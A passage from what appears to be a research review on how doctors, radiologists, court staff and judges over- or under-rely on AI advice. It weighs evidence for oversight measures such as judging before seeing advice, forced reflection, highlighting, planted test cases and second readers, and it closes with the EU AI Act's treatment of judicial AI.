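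A radiologist who reaches a view first can still be misled by bad advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which researchers secretly altered 30 per cent of the software's output. Radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1 per cent of cases when they saw it before deciding, and moved from a correct reading towards the wrong one in 33.9 per cent when they saw it afterwards.

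### Doctors and language models

Radiology software usually marks a spot on an image, whereas a language model offers a diagnosis with reasons, which is closer to what a judge gets from a generative assistant. In an early trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. Doctors with access had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with better results. In one, GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about treatment, but they took longer. In the other, from 2026, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming a view.

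These trials used whatever advice the model gave, but in a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, researchers planted errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases.

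Doctors given unchanged advice scored 84.9 per cent for their reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a margin of error of about six. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. Only three of the six cases in the flawed-advice group contained errors, so the harm in those cases was probably greater than the average. If the other three were unaffected, the reasoning gap in the flawed cases would be about 28 points.

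As in the mammography experiment, no group worked without AI, so the trial does not show that these doctors would have done better alone. Every doctor had also taken the course, as Sánchez points out, so the training may have reduced the harm, though it clearly did not remove it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors trained to use AI worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 and received flawed advice in three. Doctors who also saw ratings of each recommendation's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of 1.4 to 13.9 points, but it suggests that some of the harm from flawed advice is avoidable.

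#### Agreement is not always deference

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the software may have made the mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* by having the software produce suggestions in every consultation but display them in only some. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients.

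When the software's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who could not. Seeing the advice could therefore account for at most 17 percentage points of the agreement, and that difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the software helped. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the software and 62.3 per cent without it. However, the doctors without it had no reference materials, which makes the gain look larger than it would be in a normal surgery, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the software.

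#### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone. They then saw an AI answer, with sources to help them judge it, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Of 736 decisions, doctors changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

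The doctors also judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who saw no support in the sources kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported the AI kept it in only 8 of 23.

These numbers are small, and the wrong answers were not randomly assigned plausible sources. The ones that had them may have been answers to harder questions, where doctors were already less sure of themselves. But the result strengthens the worry about the Los Angeles assistant, that a genuine quotation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

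### When clinicians dismiss the warnings

Hospital software also interrupts clinicians with alerts, for instance when a new prescription might react badly with a drug the patient already takes. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87 per cent. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding becomes a habit after enough false alarms, and clinicians miss the alerts that could prevent harm, a problem known as alert fatigue.

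*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* points out that researchers often infer fatigue from the override rate itself. That is a mistake if the alerts are poor. One large hospital's software produced an average of 48 alerts for each patient admitted, and a later review found that 92 per cent had no clinical significance. A perfectly attentive doctor who dismissed those and acted on the rest would have had an override rate of 92 per cent. The hospital later cut the number of alerts by three-quarters.

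Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record. Other alerts rely on weak predictions. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone outside Epic had tested it. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it, 88 per cent of its alerts were false and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. No doctor could have discovered this at the bedside, because each saw only a few of the alerts and had no count of the cases the model missed.

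As with judges, the reasons for overrides are more informative than the rate. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6 per cent of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, most often because they wanted to repeat the measurement, which is sensible after a single high reading. Clinicians overrode 37 per cent of alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers, according to the counts in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. The same counts imply that they overrode 60 per cent when the patient had taken such a drug before and 4 per cent when the patient had not. They were evidently responding to something about the patient, though earlier use does not prove that the drug was safe.

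Clinicians also ignore good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. A language model reviewed some clinicians' notes and raised a red alert if it detected a serious problem. Experts later examined 1,000 of these alerts and judged about 92 per cent of the advice entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The experts thought that 71.6 per cent of the clinicians' decisions about the advice were unjustified.

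The software did not significantly reduce treatment failure, which affected about 2 per cent of patients with or without it. This may be partly because clinicians ignored its advice, but failures were also so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors. Lack of training does not obviously explain why they ignored advice, because inexperienced radiologists followed advice more than experienced ones did.

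### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

People can use advice badly without ignoring it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image, and sometimes also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. They varied widely in skill, and the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them.

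Clinical history made the radiologists' assessments slightly more accurate. The AI's predictions did not improve accuracy on average, even though the radiologists' estimates moved 18 per cent closer to them. As in Wisconsin, the average combined opposite effects, because the predictions improved accuracy when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and reduced it when its prediction was uncertain.

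Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. It works with odds, where 1 to 1 means a probability of 50 per cent and 4 to 1 means 80 per cent. In simplified form:

odds after advice = own odds × (strength of AI evidence)^b

The strength of the evidence is how many times more often the AI gives such a prediction when the condition is present than when it is absent. The weight a person gives this evidence is b, which is 1 for someone who weighs it correctly. Suppose a radiologist's own odds that the condition is present are 1 to 1 and the AI evidence has a strength of 4. If her b is 1, she multiplies her odds by 4 and ends at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If her b is 0.5, she multiplies them by only 2, the square root of 4, and ends at 67 per cent. The radiologists' b was below 1, so they gave the AI's advice too little weight, which is a form of algorithm aversion.

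The harm comes from a second mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence. Underweighting cannot explain it, because a radiologist who adjusts her estimate too little in the right direction is still better off than one who does not adjust it at all. The AI's prediction and the radiologist's estimate are both based on the same shadow on the same image. If she has already taken the shadow fully into account, the prediction based on it adds no information, so its true strength is 1 and she should stay at 50 per cent. If she treats it as new evidence with a strength of 4, she moves to 67 per cent even when she gives it half weight.

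A judge could easily do the same with a PSA score. She reads that the defendant missed a hearing last year and raises her estimate of the risk. Then she sees a failure-to-appear score that is high largely because of that missed hearing, and raises her estimate again.

This model also helps reconcile the experiment with the one by Dratsch and colleagues, where radiologists seemed to trust the software too much. Someone who gives every prediction half the weight it deserves will gain too little from the correct ones and still be drawn towards the wrong ones. The settings also differed. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single definite rating from a product that had just been right ten times in a row, while Agarwal's saw probabilities, many of them in the middle of the range.

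The AI in Agarwal's experiment dates from 2019 and was given only the X-ray, so a current system would probably add more information. But better predictions alone would not teach people which part of a prediction is new to them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and seldom to both together.

### Colonoscopy after the software is switched off

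The most direct medical evidence of the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the screen during the examination. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software. Some took place in the three months before the centres introduced it, and the rest in the three months after.

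Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5, and it remained after adjustment for other recorded differences.

This was an observational study, so examinations were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the change. Patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the records do not show, detection may already have been falling, or the season may have affected the results. Once the software was available, doctors may also have reserved it for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, leaving patients who seemed less likely to have them for examinations without it. Comparison with centres that never adopted the software could rule out some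 of these explanations.

Even if the software caused the decline, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have grown used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively without one. That habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to tell, and nobody has yet shown the same effect in another specialty.

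A decline would not necessarily make the software a bad bargain. In two randomised trials, it raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma by about 14 and 9 points. Suppose that a clinic gains 14 points whenever it uses the software and loses 6 whenever it does not. If p is the share of examinations with the software, the clinic finds more adenomas overall when

14p > 6(1 − p)

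which is true if p is above 30 per cent. With a gain of 9 points, p has to be above 40 per cent. The figures come from different hospitals, so this is only a rough guide. It does show who would bear the cost, namely the patients whose doctor has to work without the software, perhaps because it has broken down.

### What carries over to courts

Like judges, doctors are professionals who work under time pressure and answer for their decisions, so their mistakes with AI are better evidence about judges than those of students in a simulated cockpit. Doctors followed wrong advice, overlooked what the software missed and underused good predictions. Judges probably do all of these things sometimes, but the size of each effect is much less likely to be the same in courts.

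Doctors get feedback on their decisions more often than judges do, but it helps less than one might expect. In an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 invented patients and learned straight away whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70 per cent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it.

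The doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56 per cent of those with the second label. When later asked to rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both. They had left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they saw little of how such patients fared without the drug. Judges who detain nearly everyone with a high score face a worse version of this problem. They rarely see what high-scoring people do after release, and they won't learn it from more years on the bench.

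Doctors also agree less about the right answer than it first appears. Most of the conditions in Agarwal's X-rays have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill, which is the selective labels problem again. The researchers therefore used the average opinion of five specialists as the standard. Courts can do something similar for questions about documents, as the Los Angeles audit showed. But a panel could not use this method to settle whether a sentence was just, because its members might agree on every fact and still disagree about what punishment should achieve.

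The radiologists in Agarwal's study spent 2.8 minutes on each patient, slightly less than the Los Angeles attorneys have for each request. But a radiologist has the whole image in view and can inspect a marked spot in seconds, while an attorney has to search a long file. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points people to something they can check easily, and helps less when it offers a conclusion that takes as much work to verify as to reach. No trial has tested this directly, but it fits the evidence from both fields. If Sánchez is right, the mammography results are a better guide to software that finds a date in a file than to software that drafts an order.

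Unlike hospitals, courts have opposing lawyers who can challenge a recommendation at a contested hearing. If the lawyers can see what the software produced, the large drops in the experiments with wrong advice probably overstate the danger at these hearings. The experiments are more relevant to summaries that a judge reads alone and to claims that nobody contests.

Screening programmes use a second reader to catch errors, a role the opposing party plays in court. In the MASAI trial, only one reader examined the images of most women to whom the AI gave low risk scores, and the researchers could judge whether this was safe because they counted the cancers that appeared later. A court that relaxed its checks on routine filings would need a similar way to measure missed errors, such as a regular audit of the filings it had approved.

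## Which changes to tools and routines make people check more carefully?

Researchers have tried to make people check more carefully by changing the conditions under which they check, such as when they see the advice, what they must do before accepting it and how often they come across an error. They took this approach because the vigilance experiments showed that urging people to concentrate doesn't work, and because an audit can measure how many errors a court's reviewers miss but won't reduce that number.

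### Judging before seeing the advice

Most tools give their answer first, and someone who only has to confirm an answer may never form their own. In Catalonia, prison officials see a prisoner's risk level from a system called RisCanvi and then confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagree with the system only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it classes as high-risk reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials defer blindly, because officials help select the information the system uses, and a second person has to approve any change.

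In two experiments, Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's answer. In the first, 150 people in Spain, few of them with any legal background, read three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements pointing to either guilt or innocence, and participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system's answer matched the evidence in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. About half the participants saw the AI's answer, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The others gave their own judgment first.

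On the third case, 66 per cent of those who judged first were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen the AI's wrong answer. When the people who had judged first then saw that answer, their accuracy fell to 43 per cent, and at least 17 of the 49 who had been right gave up the right answer. The other group scored 34 per cent when they confirmed or changed the same answer, and the difference between 43 and 34 per cent could be due to chance.

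The AI's wrong advice made more people unsure than it persuaded. Of the 150 people, 25 accepted its wrong answer, 67 chose "medium" and 58 gave the right answer. In court, that uncertainty could still do harm, because a judge who moves from "low" to "medium" may impose conditions that the defendant doesn't need.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, and the AI's advice was wrong in three of them. When the evidence in those three pointed to innocence, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had already seen the advice. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Again the advantage of judging first disappeared once everyone had seen the advice, with 31 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other getting all three cases right.

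Judging before seeing the AI's advice therefore protects the first judgment but not necessarily the final one. The radiologists who saw altered advice after deciding had the same difficulty. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate alone and then, on average, moved it about halfway to the AI's figure. This is not a mistake in itself, since the average of two estimates is often better than either.

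Agudo and colleagues note that participants in one of Ben Green and Yiling Chen's experiments predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they recorded their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

The main drawback of having judges form a view before they see the AI's output is the time it takes. This might take a minute with a bail score, but a judge who worked out the result and the main reasons before opening an AI draft would lose much of the time the draft was meant to save.

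Agudo and colleagues suggest a stronger version, in which a person decides first, the AI gives a second opinion and someone else examines any disagreement. A person swayed by the AI's advice would then not make the final decision. The arrangement would also add a lot of work. In Wisconsin, the judge disagreed with the PSA in 30 per cent of the cases where the judge had not seen its recommendation, and someone else would have had to examine each of those disagreements.

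### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

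Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had a forcing function, which required them to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The middle row is an estimate from the published averages.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing function |
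|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing function were right more than three times as often as those who saw the suggestion immediately, though they would have done even better without any AI. The three types of forcing function worked about equally well. Overall accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because people who stopped to think also rejected a few more correct suggestions.

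If these differences held for other tools, forcing would reduce errors only when

19e > 5(1 − e)

where e is again the tool's error rate. It would have to be above about 21 per cent. The threshold is very rough, and the 5-point loss on correct suggestions could be chance. But a court with a tool that is wrong 5 per cent of the time should not assume that more friction will mean fewer mistakes.

People also disliked the forcing designs, even though these helped them, and rated them as more complex. Those who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy effortful thinking. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only those people improved significantly when the AI was wrong. But their success rate at picking out the ingredient rose from 8 to 29 per cent, and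 everyone else's rose from 9 to 26 per cent, so the gap may be small.

A later experiment used a task closer to drafting an order. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third had to do both. A fourth group went straight to the draft.

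Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not add to mental effort. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, however, so a court that chose prompts by staff preference might choose the less effective one. A judge could be asked, for example, what a draft assumes about when a debt fell due. A short experiment cannot show whether she would still think about the question after answering it five hundred times.

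### Explanations and highlighted passages

An explanation can help people catch an AI's error if it gives a bad reason for a bad answer, but some errors don't show up in the explanation. In the meal experiment, the AI's errors came from not recognising the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. It then explained why some other ingredient would be a good one to replace, using figures for carbohydrate and flavour. Those figures could be reasonable even though the AI had missed the ingredient that mattered.

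Participants could have found the error by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the picture, but people who saw the explanation immediately followed the wrong suggestion in 64 per cent of their answers. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of examining its content. Their own experiment doesn't show how much harm the explanations did, because no group received suggestions without explanations.

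A free-form explanation comes from the same system as the answer, so one misreading can produce both, whereas a page citation takes the reader to text the system did not write. The Los Angeles assistant's citations work this way, but a genuine passage can still seem to support a wrong answer, as it did for some of the dermatologists.

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared two AI aids for reading legal documents. The researchers gave 206 American law students three complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and asked about the facts and the strength of each case. They randomly gave students a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, both or neither. The highlighting shaded each word according to how much it had influenced the AI's summary.

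Students without AI took about 22 minutes on average, and students with highlighting took just under 16, or 30 per cent less. Accuracy was between 85 and 88 per cent in every group. The summary saved no time, and students with both were slower than those with highlighting alone. Students with highlighting were as likely as the others to read to the end of the document, so they don't seem to have saved time by skipping the last pages.

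The trial doesn't show that highlighting helps people catch an AI's mistakes. Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints for which two lawyers had both judged the AI's summary good enough to publish (58 of a random sample of 100), so nobody had to notice a false summary. They also describe an earlier study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting cut the time that two legal editors took to check an AI summary from 148 seconds to 83. The editors said that it increased their trust in the summaries, but nobody measured how many errors they caught. Highlighting may have helped them find the evidence faster, or it may have made them complacent.

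Highlighting costs little once the software exists. The risk is that a reviewer assumes an unshaded passage is unimportant, when the model may have missed it.

### Paying people to find errors

In *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making*, Li and Fan rewarded people for identifying and correcting biased predictions. In the first of two experiments, the reward reduced bias without making the predictions less accurate. In the second, they compared it with a reward for accuracy, and the reward for correcting bias had a greater advantage among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

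Such rewards have to grow as a tool improves. Suppose that a reviewer receives a bonus b for each error she corrects. As before, e is the share of outputs that are wrong and d is the chance that a check corrects a wrong one. If the effort of one check is worth c to her, checking pays only when

b > c ÷ (e × d)

If c is $1 and d is 0.6, the bonus must be more than $33 for a tool that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and more than $167 for one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon that also concludes that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate.

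A court could hardly offer such a bonus to a judge, because it would give the judge a financial interest in disagreeing with the tool. Court staff who earned a bonus for every rejected filing would have a reason to reject valid ones. To avoid this, the court would have to pay only for correct rejections, which requires cases whose answers it already knows.

### Planting test cases

Airports test baggage screeners with software that projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who reports one learns at once that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require these tests, partly to identify screeners who miss too much. They also found that some of the projected images look unrealistic, which could make the tests less useful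 because screeners might learn to spot fakes instead of weapons.

Planted cases may also help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only a tenth of the 250 real screens contained a T, and students got no feedback on any of the real screens. Adding 50 test screens with feedback made students more likely to find the T on the real screens, with hardly any change in false alarms. In earlier research, making people wait before they answered did not stop them from missing rare targets, and neither did showing them which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at.

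The benefit was narrow, however. In a second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When every test screen contained the same letter, students got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking suggested that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the tests. A court that tested staff only with missing signatures might therefore make them better at noticing missing signatures but not other errors.

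The justice system has a precedent in the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016), which sends test materials through its normal workflow so that analysts in five sections do not know whether they are working on a real case. From 2015 to 2018 the laboratory completed 901 of these tests, and analysts recognised only 51 of them.

Default judgments would suit this method well because reviewers work from files. A court could put an invented request with a known defect in the queue and withdraw it before any judgment took effect. The method would not suit bail hearings, because an invented defendant cannot appear in person and showing the judge a false score for a real defendant would put that person's liberty at risk. A court could still use invented criminal records to test the staff who fill in risk assessments, or test judges during training.

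In Los Angeles, 300 test files a year would add 1 per cent to the court's 30,000 requests and, at four minutes each, take 20 hours of staff time. If reviewers caught 60 per cent of the planted defects, the court would know its detection rate for those defects to within about six percentage points. It should not use the results to rank individual reviewers, because the margin of error for someone who had seen 20 test files would be more than 20 points.

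Such a small number of tests probably wouldn't make anyone more attentive. Becker and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone, and their test screens raised the share of screens with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. About 4 per cent of the audited Los Angeles cases had a major defect. To reach 25 per cent, the court would have to add 28 defective test files for every 100 real ones. The court can therefore measure detection with little extra work, but improving detection this way would mean over a quarter more work.

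### Practice without the tool

Reviewers also need to keep the skills they check with. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model of an organisation whose staff check work with the help of software. In the paper's example, staff and software together catch 99.3 per cent of errors with the best software and 86.8 per cent with the weakest. But the organisation with the best software no longer finds it worth paying for staff to practise. When its software breaks down, its staff at first catch only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent at the organisation with the weakest software.

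These percentages come from the model's assumptions and were not observed, but the reasoning applies to any court that relies on software to check its drafts. By the same reasoning, a promise to retrain people after a breakdown is not enough, because errors get through before the training is finished.

Some industries require a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan note that American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and that airline pilots need three take-offs and landings every 90 days. A court could ask each clerk to review a few filings a week without the software. The court would lose the time the software saves on those filings, and the argument for doing this in courts still relies on analogy with other industries.

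### Lighter caseloads and a second reader

All of these measures depend on the reviewer having time to check. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high, by 2 per cent at first and then faster. Breaks can help people recover.

Better software can increase the workload by bringing in more cases. *Flow-by-Flow* describes an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to produce. If better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%, since 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

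One simple remedy is to allow more time per case. Giving the Los Angeles attorneys ten minutes per request instead of four would take 3,000 more hours a year, or roughly two full-time jobs. The law students, who had ten minutes, caught about 75 per cent of defects without the assistant. If attorneys did as well on major defects, they would prevent about 900 wrongful judgments a year, with a little over three extra hours of work for each. This estimate is optimistic, because the students also had a checklist and fresh training, and they rejected many valid filings. Some courts might still find the change worthwhile if each prevented judgment took several times as many hours.

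A second reader helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each misses 40 per cent of defects independently, 16 per cent will get past both. But some defects are hard for everyone to spot, and if the second reader misses 80 per cent of what the first one missed, 32 per cent of all defects will get past both. Becker and colleagues report mixed results on whether a second searcher makes people less likely to miss rare targets, and in Skitka's flight simulator experiment, pairs did no better than individuals.

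A second reader who knows what the first decided can be less careful. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) therefore has a second firearms examiner look at the evidence without knowing the first examiner's findings. A court could do the same with a random tenth of its files, which would add about a tenth to its total reading time.

### Chen's four stages

Chen (2023), in *Incremental AI*, argues that courts should no longer begin with software that recommends a decision. Judges in Kentucky followed such recommendations selectively, and disparities grew. Chen expects judges to pay more attention to a tool that helps them understand and improve their own judgment than to one that tells them the answer, because they see themselves as moral decision-makers who can be right or wrong, good or bad.

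Chen would introduce the software in four stages, so that judges get used to each before the next. Chen and Manuel Ramos Maqueda describe a project for each stage in an account published by DIME, the World Bank's impact evaluation group.

| Stage | What the software does | Project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Support tool | Speeds up routine steps, such as filling in forms | A website that estimates an asylum seeker's chances |
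| 2. Choice monitor | Points out inconsistencies and reminds the judge of her own decisions in similar cases | An app that compares a judge's decisions with her past ones |
| 3. Coach | Reports how her decisions turned out and what patterns they show | Performance reports for court managers in Chile |
| 4. Community of experts | Adds colleagues' decisions and patterns | A platform where Peruvian mediators rate one another's advice |

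The first stage is harmless if the software fills in a case number, but if it fills in "low risk", the judge sees an answer before she has thought about the case. That order did worse in the simulated trials. After months of correct forms, she could also stop checking before the more ambitious stages begin.

The choice monitor would make a judge more consistent, which is not the same as making her more accurate. For a judge who estimates risk, the two are related by a standard formula:

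average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is how far a judge's estimates are from the truth on average, and noise is how much they typically vary around that average. Suppose the true risk is 20 per cent and her estimates average 40 per cent, with a typical variation of 10 points. Her average squared error is 20² + 10² = 500. A monitor that removed all the noise would reduce it to 400. Feedback that halved the bias without changing the noise would reduce it to 200. The monitor would be better for a judge with little bias and a lot of noise. In the New York bail study, a model that imitated the judges did better than they did, which suggests that removing noise helps.

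Reminders can also entrench an old mistake. Suppose a judge has always jailed defendants with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a poor predictor of risk. When she is about to release one, the monitor flags this as inconsistent with her record. If she cares about being consistent, she may jail the defendant after all. Chen's own work with Plonsky suggests that this motive can mislead judges, because they attributed asylum judges' growing leniency during a run of cases to a wish to be consistent.

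The scheme needs the outcome feedback in the third stage to correct bias. But a bail judge would get feedback only on the people she released, which is known as the selective labels problem. The court could show her how similar defendants fared under more lenient judges, which would help with groups of cases but not with any single one. For a sentence or an asylum claim, there may be no later event that shows whether the decision was right.

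Colleagues' patterns in the fourth stage are useful only if the colleagues are good at the task. Most of the 62 bail judges whom Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe made decisions worse by overriding the algorithm, so copying the typical colleague would spread poor habits. The plan for the Peruvian platform is to pass on the answers that users rate most highly, but those ratings measure popularity. Where a court knows the results of its judges' decisions, it would do better to use them to choose whose patterns to share.

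We can learn little about checking from the trials so far. In Chile, researchers randomly chose which court managers received information comparing their court's performance with that of others. DIME reports that this made courts more productive, though not on every measure. In Kenya and Senegal, reports on the causes of delay reduced adjournments by 20 and 40 per cent. People who run courts evidently respond to such feedback. This may be because they care how they see themselves, but they may equally care how their superiors see them. All of these trials measured speed, which a court can increase by checking less. The asylum website, the judges' app and the Peruvian platform were still in development when Chen and Ramos Maqueda described them.

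### Which measures have the best evidence in courts?

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on overseeing AI for consisting mostly of artificial checking tasks or high-level theory. This criticism largely applies to the research on these measures. None of the experiments counted how many of a tool's errors sitting judges caught. The Pakistani trial randomly assigned training to real judges, but it showed a change in what they asked the tool to do, not in how well they checked its answers. The table ranks the measures by how directly the evidence bears on courts.

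| Rank | Measure | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Links to source passages | Law students reviewing real court files | Faster, and slightly more defects caught |
| 2 | Highlighting | Law students reading real complaints | Faster, but nobody tested error-catching |
| 3 | Judging first | Members of the public in simulated criminal cases | Better first judgments, similar final ones |
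| 4 | Forced reflection | Online participants choosing food or writing | Less over-reliance, but no overall gain in accuracy on the food task |
| 5 | Planted test cases | A forensic laboratory and letter searches | Workable, but improves detection only of similar errors |
| 6 | Lighter caseloads and second readers | Airport screeners and laboratory searches | Workload matters; second readers have mixed results |
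| 7 | Rewards for finding errors | Two experiments on biased predictions | Less bias at the same accuracy |
| 8 | Chen's monitor, coach and colleagues' patterns | A trial with court managers, and prototypes | More output, but nobody tested checking |

The lower-ranked measures are close together, and one good trial in a court could change their order. Planted test cases may be worth trying sooner than their rank suggests, because a court that knows its detection rate can test whether the other measures improve it.

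## Can legal rules secure real oversight by judges?

Planted test cases and longer reviews cost money, so many courts will adopt them only if a rule requires them. Most current rules impose a cheaper requirement, making the judge responsible for checking the software without specifying how. This establishes who is to blame for a missed error but does little to help the judge notice errors.

### What the EU AI Act requires

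The AI Act (European Union, 2024) classifies as high-risk AI systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to a particular case. Its preamble excludes purely administrative software, such as a program that removes names from judgments before publication.

The Default Assistant from Los Angeles would almost certainly count as high-risk in Europe, because it recommends whether a request meets legal requirements. Software that only sorts filings into queues probably would not. A points checklist like the PSA may not be an AI system under the Act, since the preamble excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. But researchers derived the PSA's factors from data, so a European court could reasonably decide either way.

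General chatbots are harder to classify because the classification depends on what a company intends its system to be used for, and they aren't made for judges. If a court adopts one to apply the law to its cases, the court may legally become its provider and take on a software company's duties. The scheme hardly fits the case of an intern who uses a chatbot without telling anyone.

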